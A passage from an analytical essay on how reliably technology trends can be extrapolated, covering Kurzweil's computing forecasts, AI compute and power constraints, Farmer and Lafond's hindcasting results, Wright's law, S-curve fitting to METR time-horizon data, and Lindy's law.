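But Kurzweil chose his sequence knowing how it ended. His chart shows "famous" machines, and a computer usually becomes famous by outdoing earlier ones. He also started with the technology that succeeded and traced its ancestors, so his history was bound to contain a successor that arrived in time. A fairer test would list technologies approaching their limits, without knowledge of what came next, and count how many were replaced by something that kept improving at the same pace. The list would include passenger jets, which fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Nordhaus also found no clear growth in computing per dollar before 1945, so the electromechanical machines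 early in the sequence had no exponential trend for later technologies to continue.

Even taken at face value, Kurzweil's five technologies give only four handovers from one to the next. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from a short run of successes. After n successes in n attempts, it puts the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of a fifth handover is then 83 per cent, and the chance that the next three all happen is about 63 per cent. These odds are decent but not high enough to establish a law, and the way Kurzweil selected his cases should lower them.

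In 2001 Kurzweil also wrote that it was "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would follow flat chips in the 2010s. He listed carbon nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing as other candidates. Manufacturers now stack memory in layers, and AI chips depend on it. But processors still calculate with silicon transistors, mostly in a single layer, and gains in computing per dollar slowed after 2015. Kurzweil could reply that GPUs and Google's TPUs are the new technology, but they are new designs that use the same kind of transistor. If any new design counts as a successor, it is almost impossible to show that a successor failed to arrive.

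### Power, chips and money

AI training compute is growing four- or fivefold a year, and the ultimate physical limits on computing are still far away. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and present chips use vastly more than that for each operation. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips will keep improving by about 40 per cent a year. But that offsets only a small part of the growth in compute, so the largest training runs need more electricity every year.

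Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. All the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In an earlier study, Epoch extended the trend for single AI supercomputers. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that the leading machine of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, as much power as nine nuclear reactors supply. According to Epoch's study, companies could probably find the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses nearly that much power.

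Companies can get round this by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The limit of about a year on run length is harder to avoid. Epoch AI reports that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. If runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 3.4 times a year instead of 4.8, unless companies add hardware faster.

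Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, considers these constraints together and concludes that growth will probably continue until 2030. The largest models would then use about 1,000 times as much training compute as the leading models of 2025. Epoch had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, after looking at power, chip manufacturing, data and the delays in moving data during training. According to the 2025 report, growth could still slow, mainly if investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly, or chips and energy run short.

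The 2025 report's figures can also be used to estimate when chip supply would limit the trend. One large training run occupies about 2.5 per cent of the world's leading AI chips, and the total capacity of those chips grows 2.3 times a year. If runs stop getting longer and training compute still grows four- to fivefold a year, a single run would occupy all of those chips within five to seven years, between 2030 and 2032. Companies would have to stop growing their runs at that rate well before then, because they also need chips to serve their customers. However, the world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, and if it kept growing that fast, the limit would come between 2032 and 2038 instead.

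The 2026 analysis applies similar reasoning to whole companies, using estimates that Epoch AI calls tentative. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips, weighted by their power. OpenAI's computing has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate from a combined share of 20 per cent, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

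To keep up fourfold growth after that point, the industry would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even as chips get cheaper. This spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, the amount Kurzweil expected the world to spend on all computing in the mid-2040s. It takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and roughly equal today's world output by 2034.

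Epoch AI expects progress to continue when this happens, because even with a flat budget, companies would keep adding chips for years, and newer chips would be better. But it concludes that computing can't keep growing at the recent pace unless AI dramatically speeds up the growth of the whole economy. This makes the long-range versions of the argument partly circular. Until about 2030, a forecaster can reasonably take the growth of computing as given and ask how it will affect society. In a forecast for 2045, growth continues at that pace only if AI has already transformed the economy, which is what the forecast was supposed to show.

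## How accurate are extrapolated technology trends when tested?

Forecasters who understood the causes behind Moore's law had some warning that it would slow, but little idea of when. Another approach is to ignore the causes and check how often simple extrapolation has worked. Hindcasting does this by hiding all the prices in a series after a certain year, forecasting them from the earlier prices, and comparing the forecasts with the real prices. This is a more reliable test than checking how closely a curve fits the data used to draw it, because a curve with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost any data.

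Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran a large test of this kind. They collected records for 66 technologies, including transistors, hard disks, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They wanted to study technologies that improve, so they dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, leaving 53. Many of the records cover only 15 or 20 years, too few to test a forecasting method on one technology alone. To pool the results, they assumed that all 53 technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in their average rate of improvement and volatility.

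### Cost as a random walk

The usual way to extend a cost trend is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs, which treats any departure from the line as temporary. If solar panels get more expensive for three years because materials are scarce, the forecast for the fourth year drops back to the line. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost instead, which gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

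Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. In their basic model, it changes each year by the rule

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. The shock n(t) is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K, so K measures how volatile the technology is. This series is a random walk with drift. Its shocks accumulate, because a bad year raises the cost in every later year unless a good year cancels it.

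To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average yearly change over the last m years, written μ̂, and extend it from the latest cost. The forecast is y(t) + μ̂τ. The actual outcome will be y(t) + μτ plus τ new shocks, so

error = (μ − μ̂)τ + the sum of τ shocks.

The variance of the error, meaning its average squared size, has two parts:

- **Accumulated shocks.** The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ shocks contribute τK².
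- **A misjudged slope.** The estimated drift is an average of m yearly changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². This part contributes K²τ²/m.

Past shocks distort the slope and future shocks move the cost away from the forecast. The model treats them as independent, so these variances add up as well:

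variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Future shocks would cause forecast errors even if the forecaster knew the trend's slope exactly. The error from misestimating the slope grows faster with the horizon, and it becomes the larger part once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. With 20 years of data, shocks cause most of the expected error in a 10-year forecast, but the slope estimate causes most of it in a 40-year forecast.

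### What 6,391 forecasts showed

Farmer and Lafond made every forecast that their data allowed, using only the latest five yearly changes each time. This produced 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. Such a short window leaves more years to forecast, but it also makes K hard to estimate, which they accounted for.

The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the basic formula implied. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, which here means that a good year tends to follow a good year and a bad year a bad one. Averaging prices over each calendar year is enough to produce some of this. They added it to the model by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

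yearly change = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t − 1),

where v is a fresh random shock and θ is the share that carries over. Over long horizons with plenty of data, this multiplies the variance of the error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63, which matched the observed errors best, the factor is 1.9, so the typical error is about 38 per cent larger than in the basic formula.

Farmer and Lafond had chosen 0.63 to match the errors, so some agreement was inevitable. But this single number fit the errors at all 20 horizons within the margins expected from chance, although the errors one and two years ahead were a little larger than predicted. The mix of small and large errors was also roughly as predicted. To judge the fit, they simulated thousands of artificial data sets with the same number and length of series as the real data. They needed the simulations because forecasts from overlapping years share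 many of the same shocks, so 6,391 forecasts contain much less information than 6,391 independent ones.

Estimating θ for each technology separately and averaging the results gave only about 0.25, a value the test rejected. The series are too short to show whether θ differs between technologies or whether the larger value makes up for something missing from the model.

Forecast errors shrank as the window of past data grew from 4 years to 16, by about as much as the model predicts for a constant drift. If trends had often changed direction, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. However, forecasts more than about 11 years ahead were slightly too optimistic, because costs fell more slowly than predicted.

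This is good evidence that extrapolation helps predict future costs. It is also evidence that forecasters can know how large their errors will be, though those errors may still be large. For solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. Their model gives a median price of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, but a 5 per cent chance that panels will be no cheaper than in 2013.

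### A worked example: transistors

The price of a transistor has a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24 in their data, from 37 yearly changes. A drift of −0.50 means that the price falls by about 39 per cent a year and halves every 1.4 years. Ten years ahead, the median forecast is a fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Ignoring autocorrelation, the variance of the error is

0.24² × (10 + 10²/37) = 0.0576 × 12.7 = 0.73.

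The square root, 0.855, is one standard error on the logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a factor of e^0.855, or about 2.35. The price has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling by a factor of 63 to 348.

That is a wide range for anyone setting a budget, but at half a logarithmic unit of progress per year, an error of 0.855 units amounts to only 1.7 years.

| Years ahead | Median fall in price | One standard error, as a factor | One standard error, in years of progress |
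|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 148-fold | 2.35 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 3.8 | 2.7 |

Kurzweil replied to his critics that exponential growth soon makes up for errors in the inputs. For a technology like this one, that claim therefore has statistical support, as long as the technology's drift stays the same. Adding autocorrelation of 0.63 raises the ten-year figures to a factor of 3.2 and 2.3 years, which doesn't change the conclusion much.

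But transistors are an unusually favourable case. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster are also more volatile, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A typical technology improving as fast as transistors would have a K of 0.40 and a ten-year standard error, again without autocorrelation, of 2.9 years. For solar panels, K is one and a half times the yearly rate of improvement. With autocorrelation, the standard error of the 17-year solar forecast to 2030 is about ten years of progress.

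### Does time or production drive costs down?

In its general form, Moore's law makes cost depend on the date alone. Theodore Wright proposed another rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

log cost = constant + ω × log cumulative production.

For transistors, ω is about −0.85, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 44 per cent. For solar panels it is −0.38, a cut of 23 per cent. A common explanation is that people learn by making things, so costs fall with experience rather than with time alone.

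Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasting to test six formulas on 62 technologies, including Moore's law, Wright's law, a rule based on annual production, and combinations of these. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula proposed by Nordhaus, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers removed it from the comparison. This shows why a close fit proves little. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and slow-changing products such as beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

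The two laws nearly tie for a reason that the researcher Devendra Sahal gave in 1979. If cost falls exponentially at a rate μ and cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, then cost must also follow Wright's law, with ω = μ/r. For transistors, μ is −0.498 and r is 0.582, which gives ω = −0.86, almost exactly the value measured directly. As long as production grows at a steady rate, no amount of cost data can separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

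Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with the random-walk method. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew how much the industry would produce. Even so, it did only slightly better than Moore's law. Wright's law would do better if production growth swung sharply from year to year, but cumulative production smooths out most of the swings because it keeps rising even when yearly output falls.

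The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. The 148-fold fall in transistor prices came while cumulative production grew by about 79 per cent a year. If that growth rate halved on the logarithmic scale, to 34 per cent a year, Moore's law would still predict a 148-fold fall over ten years, while Wright's law would predict about a 12-fold fall. This matters for computing because production can't keep outgrowing the rest of the economy. A forecaster who believes Wright's law should expect chip prices to fall more slowly once spending on chips levels off, even if engineers meet no new physical limit.

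The evidence doesn't settle whether Moore's law or Wright's law describes the causes. Lafond and colleagues point out that cheaper products sell more, so a link between cost and production could run in either direction. Coccia (2019), in *Technological Parasitism*, quotes a 2016 study of 28 areas of technology in which Christopher Magee and others judged Moore's law "more fundamental" for record-breaking performance across many designs and factories. In Coccia's summary, Wright's law may better suit a single design made in one factory.

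Forecasting costs with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches, uses the law to project that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. The projection assumes that the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3 per cent a year, the average since 2010. The study starts from 2010 because it finds that costs began falling faster with experience around then, so a different starting year would give a different forecast. Choices about the model can matter as much as choices about the data. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, finds that the same learning rate can lead to significantly different costs, depending on whether the modeller pools all designs and regions into one curve.

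### Models compared with experts

Expert judgement is the obvious alternative to extrapolation, but its record on technology is poor. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find experts inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with outcomes too often outside the ranges they gave. The direction of their errors varies. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasters underestimated the cost of US nuclear power by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

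*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019. One kind came from experts, who had given their forecasts in structured interviews and surveys, and the other came from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws that used only data available at the time. The comparison covered six energy technologies, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, lists as nuclear power, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar panels and two kinds of hydrogen electrolyser.

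The models did better. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely to contain the actual cost. Their medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both approaches were too pessimistic in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies and social and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which a model fitted to earlier data could not take into account.

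The test covered only six technologies from one sector over at most ten years, so it can't establish that models beat experts in general, as the researchers acknowledge. The same subsidies and material prices also affect many energy technologies, so their costs tend to move together and the six results are not independent. Probably the most useful finding is that experts gave narrower ranges than the models and missed more often, which is consistent with overconfidence.

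Wind power shows that expert forecasts and trend extrapolation can fail together. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) followed up a survey from 2015. In the five years between the surveys, costs fell below even the low figure to which experts had given a 10 per cent chance, according to Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory. By 2020, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half of what they had predicted earlier. Extending the long-run trend would also have been too pessimistic, because onshore wind costs fell by 35 to 46 per cent per doubling of capacity in those years, two to four times the long-run rate.

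Experts may do better when they rate a technology's characteristics instead of forecasting directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes 2024 work in which experts rated how complex a technology's parts were and how much each project had to customise them. Researchers then matched those ratings to the learning rates of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. The method is useful for new technologies, which have no long price record to extrapolate.

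### The sudden changes in computing per dollar

The 53 technologies include transistors and memory chips but not computing per dollar, the quantity in Kurzweil's argument. The growth rate of computing per dollar has changed abruptly at least twice. A rough check is to apply the formula using the K of 0.24 for transistors and an autocorrelation of 0.63, and see whether its error range would have been wide enough to cover those changes.

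In 2005, extending the previous five years of CPU data would have led to a forecast that computing per dollar would rise about 100-fold in ten years. According to Coyle and Hampton's figures, it rose about eightfold, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 13. With only five years of data, one standard error is a factor of 5.5, so the forecast missed by about one and a half standard errors, which is not unusual.

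The 1985 forecast that extended Nordhaus's trend by ten years did much worse. It was too low by a factor of 190, or 3.7 standard errors, a miss that should almost never happen under the model. A K of 0.44 would have brought it within two standard errors. That value is conceivable, since memory chips have a K of 0.38, but it would have made the forecast's range too wide to be of much use.

Extended to 2045, the GPU trend reaches a little under 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000. The same borrowed numbers can put an error range on this forecast. Because the trend is based on only seven years of data, one standard error is about a factor of 20. Kurzweil's figure of 10²⁶ is more than seven standard errors above the forecast, and still nearly five if the trend is assumed to be as volatile as the one for memory chips. Farmer and Lafond's results support extending a trend at a constant average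 rate, but Kurzweil's figure depends on the rate itself continuing to rise.

### Gaps in the evidence

Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies favours extrapolation. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, corn, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose at about 13 per cent a year in their data. They decided which technologies were improving by looking at each complete record, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict, which a real forecaster could not have seen. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten would probably have been dropped, although this is where extrapolation goes wrong.

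The 66 technologies were not a random sample either, because Farmer and Lafond used whatever records they could find, mostly from a database that Santa Fe Institute researchers had built from published studies. People rarely publish twenty years of prices for failed products, and Lafond and colleagues, whose data largely overlap, warn of "a strong sample bias". Measurement problems have the opposite effect, making the forecasts look worse. A 1970 television is a different product from a 1950 one, for example, and Farmer and Lafond expect better data to improve the forecasts.

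The results for long horizons also rest on very few technologies. Only 9 of the 53 have records long enough for a 20-year forecast from a five-year window. The lengths of the series imply that 121 forecasts reach exactly 20 years ahead. Of these, 54 concern American milk, which improved by 2 per cent a year, and 25 concern transistors and memory chips. Milk also accounts for a fifth of all 6,391 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond checked that the overall results hold when every technology counts equally and when half the technologies are removed at random. They also extended the test to 73 years and found little change, but beyond 34 years milk is the only technology left. Nobody has tested a 40-year forecast of a fast-improving technology in this way, and that is the kind of forecast Kurzweil made in 2005.

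Finally, these tests cover only cost forecasts. A correct forecast of the price of solar panels doesn't give the price of solar electricity, which also depends on installation, interest rates, sunshine and storage. It is an even weaker guide to how many panels people will buy. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) used tested cost forecasts to estimate what the world's energy would cost under three scenarios, and found that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars. Each scenario assumed a speed for the switch, so the cost model didn't predict it.

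Farmer and Lafond did extend one trend in use, noting that solar power could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate. They gave no tested error range for this figure but said they hoped to develop one. Solar panels have become much cheaper since then, but in 2026 solar power supplies far less than 20 per cent of the world's energy.

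## Can the data show whether a curve will bend or run away?

Farmer and Lafond's model has neither a ceiling nor acceleration. People who doubt long forecasts often argue that exponential growth cannot last and that the curve must eventually flatten into an S. Others, including Kurzweil, expect growth to keep speeding up. Each side can usually fit a curve to the past data.

### How late a ceiling becomes visible

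The standard S-curve is the logistic curve,

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. Long before t₀ the curve is almost identical to the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives a simple result. When the S-curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling,

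y = (1 − f) × the matching exponential.

A quantity at 10 per cent of its ceiling is therefore only 10 per cent below the exponential. The gap reaches a factor of two only when the quantity is at half its ceiling and can at most double.

| Share of ceiling reached, and shortfall below the exponential | Growth still possible | Initial doubling times left until halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 |
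| 10% | 10-fold | 3.2 |
| 25% | 4-fold | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2-fold | 0 |

Transistor prices show how hard it would be to see such a gap in real data. In Farmer and Lafond's records, the number of transistors that a dollar buys grows by about 0.50 a year on the natural logarithmic scale, with random yearly shocks of about 0.24. If there is a ceiling and progress has reached a tenth of it, the yearly gain has slowed only from 0.50 to 0.45, which an ordinary shock would hide. Reaching half the ceiling takes another 4.4 years, during which growth falls short of the 0.50 trend by a total of 0.59. But the random shocks over those years typically add up to about 0.50, so the shortfall is only about 1.2 standard errors, which most statisticians would attribute to chance.

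A long record doesn't necessarily show whether a curve will bend. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the total amount of oil that the United States had produced. The two fitted about equally well for more than ninety years, from 1859 to 1951, and separated only when the total had reached around 20 per cent of the S-curve's fitted ceiling.

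Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. He argues that a growth process can't have a serious impact on society before it reaches about 10 per cent of its ceiling. He compares a process below that level to a small seedling, which can easily be lost to rabbits. If computing is already changing society, it must have passed that point and can grow at most about tenfold more, which would rule out Kurzweil's singularity.

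Computing itself is a counterexample. Computers were already changing society in 1985, when banks and airlines depended on them, and by Nordhaus's figures computing per dollar rose about 1,700-fold over the next ten years.

### Why fitted ceilings land close to the present

Statistical software will fit an S-curve to almost any rising series and report a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why that number usually means little. They write growth as

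rate of growth = k × H(y) × y,

where H(y) is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. For the logistic curve, H(y) = 1 − y/L. While y is small, H is almost exactly 1, so early data reveal k but contain hardly any information about L. Late data have the opposite weakness, because they reveal the ceiling but little about the initial growth rate.

The logistic curve is a relatively easy case, because its damping starts at once and increases steadily. Other processes have no damping until late. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that are perfectly exponential until they reach half of their ceiling. Nobody could find the ceiling of such a curve from earlier data, even with unlimited, noise-free measurements. Something similar can happen when a new product spreads, since the first buyers may behave differently from the majority. The researchers also simulated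 two epidemics that differed in immunity levels and incubation periods. Case numbers were the same for 18 days and then diverged widely.

Mathematical biologists have found the same weakness in their growth models. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concludes that early data can't identify the maximum of a logistic curve. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports that the maximum can be estimated from data that extend to the middle of the growth period, but with an extremely wide confidence region.

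Early fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits made before the true inflection point tend to place it close to the date of the forecast and to set the ceiling at about twice the current level. They recommend treating such a ceiling as a lower bound unless there is reason to think that damping sets in very early.

The best remedy is information from outside the series, such as the fact that a disease can't infect more people than there are. Sandberg and colleagues also tried giving the fitting procedure the correct growth rate. They took five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated the exercise 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 without the growth rate and 1.04 with it. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because they had assumed from the start that the ceiling was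 between 0 and 2, and the middle of that range is the correct value.

### Trends that stopped and trends that didn't

People who expect growth to stop often cite travel speed. Frase (2011), in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who says that around 1950 people pictured the future in terms of faster transport. Speeds had been rising for decades, so writers expected flying cars and journeys to other planets. Instead, speed levelled off and the major advances came in computing and communications. Frase expected microprocessors to level off as well, and slower growth in computing per dollar after 2015 partly supports his prediction.

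The air speed record fits Kurzweil's pattern. Propellers gave way to jets, and each type of engine improved until it neared its limits. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the last of these technologies reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. The record has stood since 1976, but it isn't a physical limit on flight, because rocket planes had already flown about twice as fast. An engineer could have worked out how fast each engine could go, but predicting the end of the trend also required knowing what governments and airlines would pay for.

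Solar power is the standard example of a trend that continued longer than projected. Alexander describes a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares the growth of solar power with the projections in the *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report by the International Energy Agency. Year after year, the agency projected that installations would level off, but installations kept growing at about the same rate. The agency's main scenarios assume that governments keep their existing policies, so they are not pure forecasts, but many readers use them that way. Actual growth was between those projections and Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation, which was too high.

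Alexander's other example is the United Nations' population projections, which repeatedly assumed that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. In a similar case, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues report that forecasters have kept announcing an imminent world peak since then, while production has kept rising. A peer-reviewed S-curve forecast from July 2020 predicted a worldwide total of 14 million Covid-19 infections, but the actual number passed ten times that within about a year.

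Modis has had both successes and failures with S-curves. He fitted one to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, when many people expected the epidemic to keep growing exponentially. The curve levelled off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths, and data from the following decade matched it closely. In 2012 he predicted that the share of people using the internet outside the United States and the European Union would grow from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent within ten years. He allowed for a new wave of growth after a pause, but by the early 2020s well over half of the world's people were online.

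Forecasters can't use these cases to estimate how often exponential growth flattens when predicted, because writers chose them to make a point. But the cases do show that people can wrongly predict either continued growth or a slowdown.

### An S-curve fitted to AI progress

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data on time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete half the time. Their paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data would not bend until far in the future, but the new fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

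Sandberg and colleagues had warned about results like this, and the fitting method made one more likely. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10 per cent error counts equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues instead minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself. A 10 per cent error for a model with a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, while GPT-4's entire horizon is only about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). After squaring, the 18-minute error counts about twenty times as much as predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4. The fitted curve therefore depends almost entirely on models from the last year or so.

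A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of an hour or two, so a fit that put the inflection point then implied a ceiling of a few hours. Alexander lists the paper first among S-curves that forecasters saw too early, and charts the next model's result. The simple S-curve failed within months. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the longest that its tasks can measure reliably.

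Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that treats a system's performance as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. They estimate inflection points of November 2024 for the language model and June 2026 for reasoning. Together, the two S-curves can resemble a single exponential for a while, because reasoning starts to improve quickly as the gains from larger models run out. The researchers prove more generally that when several such S-curves are multiplied, growth is exponential at first, slows a little each time one of them levels off, and stops after the last one does.

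Kurzweil describes computer hardware in almost the same way, except that he says a new S-curve always begins in time to keep growth going. Ge and colleagues accept that their model can't show whether growth will continue. That depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, and they leave that question to people who know the field.

Their forecast from this model stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then flattens, so the spring results don't contradict it. METR's chart ends in May, too early to test the flattening. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, offers a partial check. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists record scores rising from 153 in November 2025 to 162 in June 2026, and Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 in September. These scores show no plateau yet, though two or three months is a short test.

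The shape of a curve also depends on the unit. The Epoch index rises in a nearly straight line, while time horizons rise exponentially. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum essay, calls these essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. A curve with an inflection point when plotted in hours may therefore have none on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but they find that some tenfold increases are harder than others. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

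Ge and colleagues describe their work as a plausible alternative to METR's view, not a refutation. They note that they tested each model on the data used to fit it, and that the comparison between curves isn't fair because each was fitted by minimising a different kind of error. A conference version, *Position*, has the subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", a firmer claim than the question in the original title. The simple S-curve was the first of the five curves they compared to fail, although it had by far the best fit on their own measure, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential.

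### Guessing from a trend's age

If nobody understands what drives a trend, its age may still help predict how long it will last. Alexander, who also helped write the AI 2027 scenario discussed below, proposes Lindy's law as the default. In his version, a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within two more years at 22 per cent.

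The calculation assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a trend's lifetime. A trend that has lasted T years ends within the next t years only if the present falls in the last part of its life, a share of t/(T + t). The chance is therefore

t / (T + t),

and 2/(7 + 2) is 22 per cent.

Under this rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. If T is 7, that chance is exactly one half when t is also 7, so the median is seven more years. The average is infinite because the rule allows a small chance of extremely long runs, and this chance falls so slowly as t grows that adding it up over all future years gives no finite total.

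The answer also depends on when the trend began. METR's line has been steeper since about 2024, and a forecaster who thinks a new trend started then would get 2/(2 + 2), or 50 per cent.

| Trend and starting date | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 10 years | Ends by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI progress, from 2024 | 50% | 83% | 90% |
| AI progress, from 2019 | 22% | 59% | 73% |
| Cheaper computing, from 1945 | 2% | 11% | 19% |

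Even the last row is debatable, because growth in computing per dollar changed pace around 1985 and again after 2005, and the count could start at either date.

Alexander uses Lindy's law against people who claim that AI will never reach some dangerous level. He says they should either offer a model of what drives AI progress or accept the law. The law supports him over two years, but over ten years his own starting date gives a 59 per cent chance that the trend will have ended. A sceptic could therefore accept Lindy's law and still expect AI to fall short of a level that is ten years away on the current trend. A change of pace in 2027 would count as an end to the trend whether progress slowed down or accelerated.

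The assumption that we are observing a trend at a random moment in its life is also doubtful, because people ask how long a trend will last when it has become impressive enough to worry them. Sandberg and colleagues add that the same reasoning works badly for predicting how high an S-curve will go, because most observations fall near the bottom or top of the curve. Lindy's law is a reasonable guard against the belief that a trend must end this year, but it is too sensitive to the choice of starting date to give a reliable probability.

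### Curves that reach infinity

In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. The best-known example is a formula for world population that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* in 1960, in a paper titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted estimates covering about two thousand years with

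population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles every time the number of years left until 2026.87 halves. This happens when the growth rate rises in proportion to the population. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the obstacles to further growth. Kurzweil expects computers that help design computers to create feedback, which would work in a similar way if it were strong enough.

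| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
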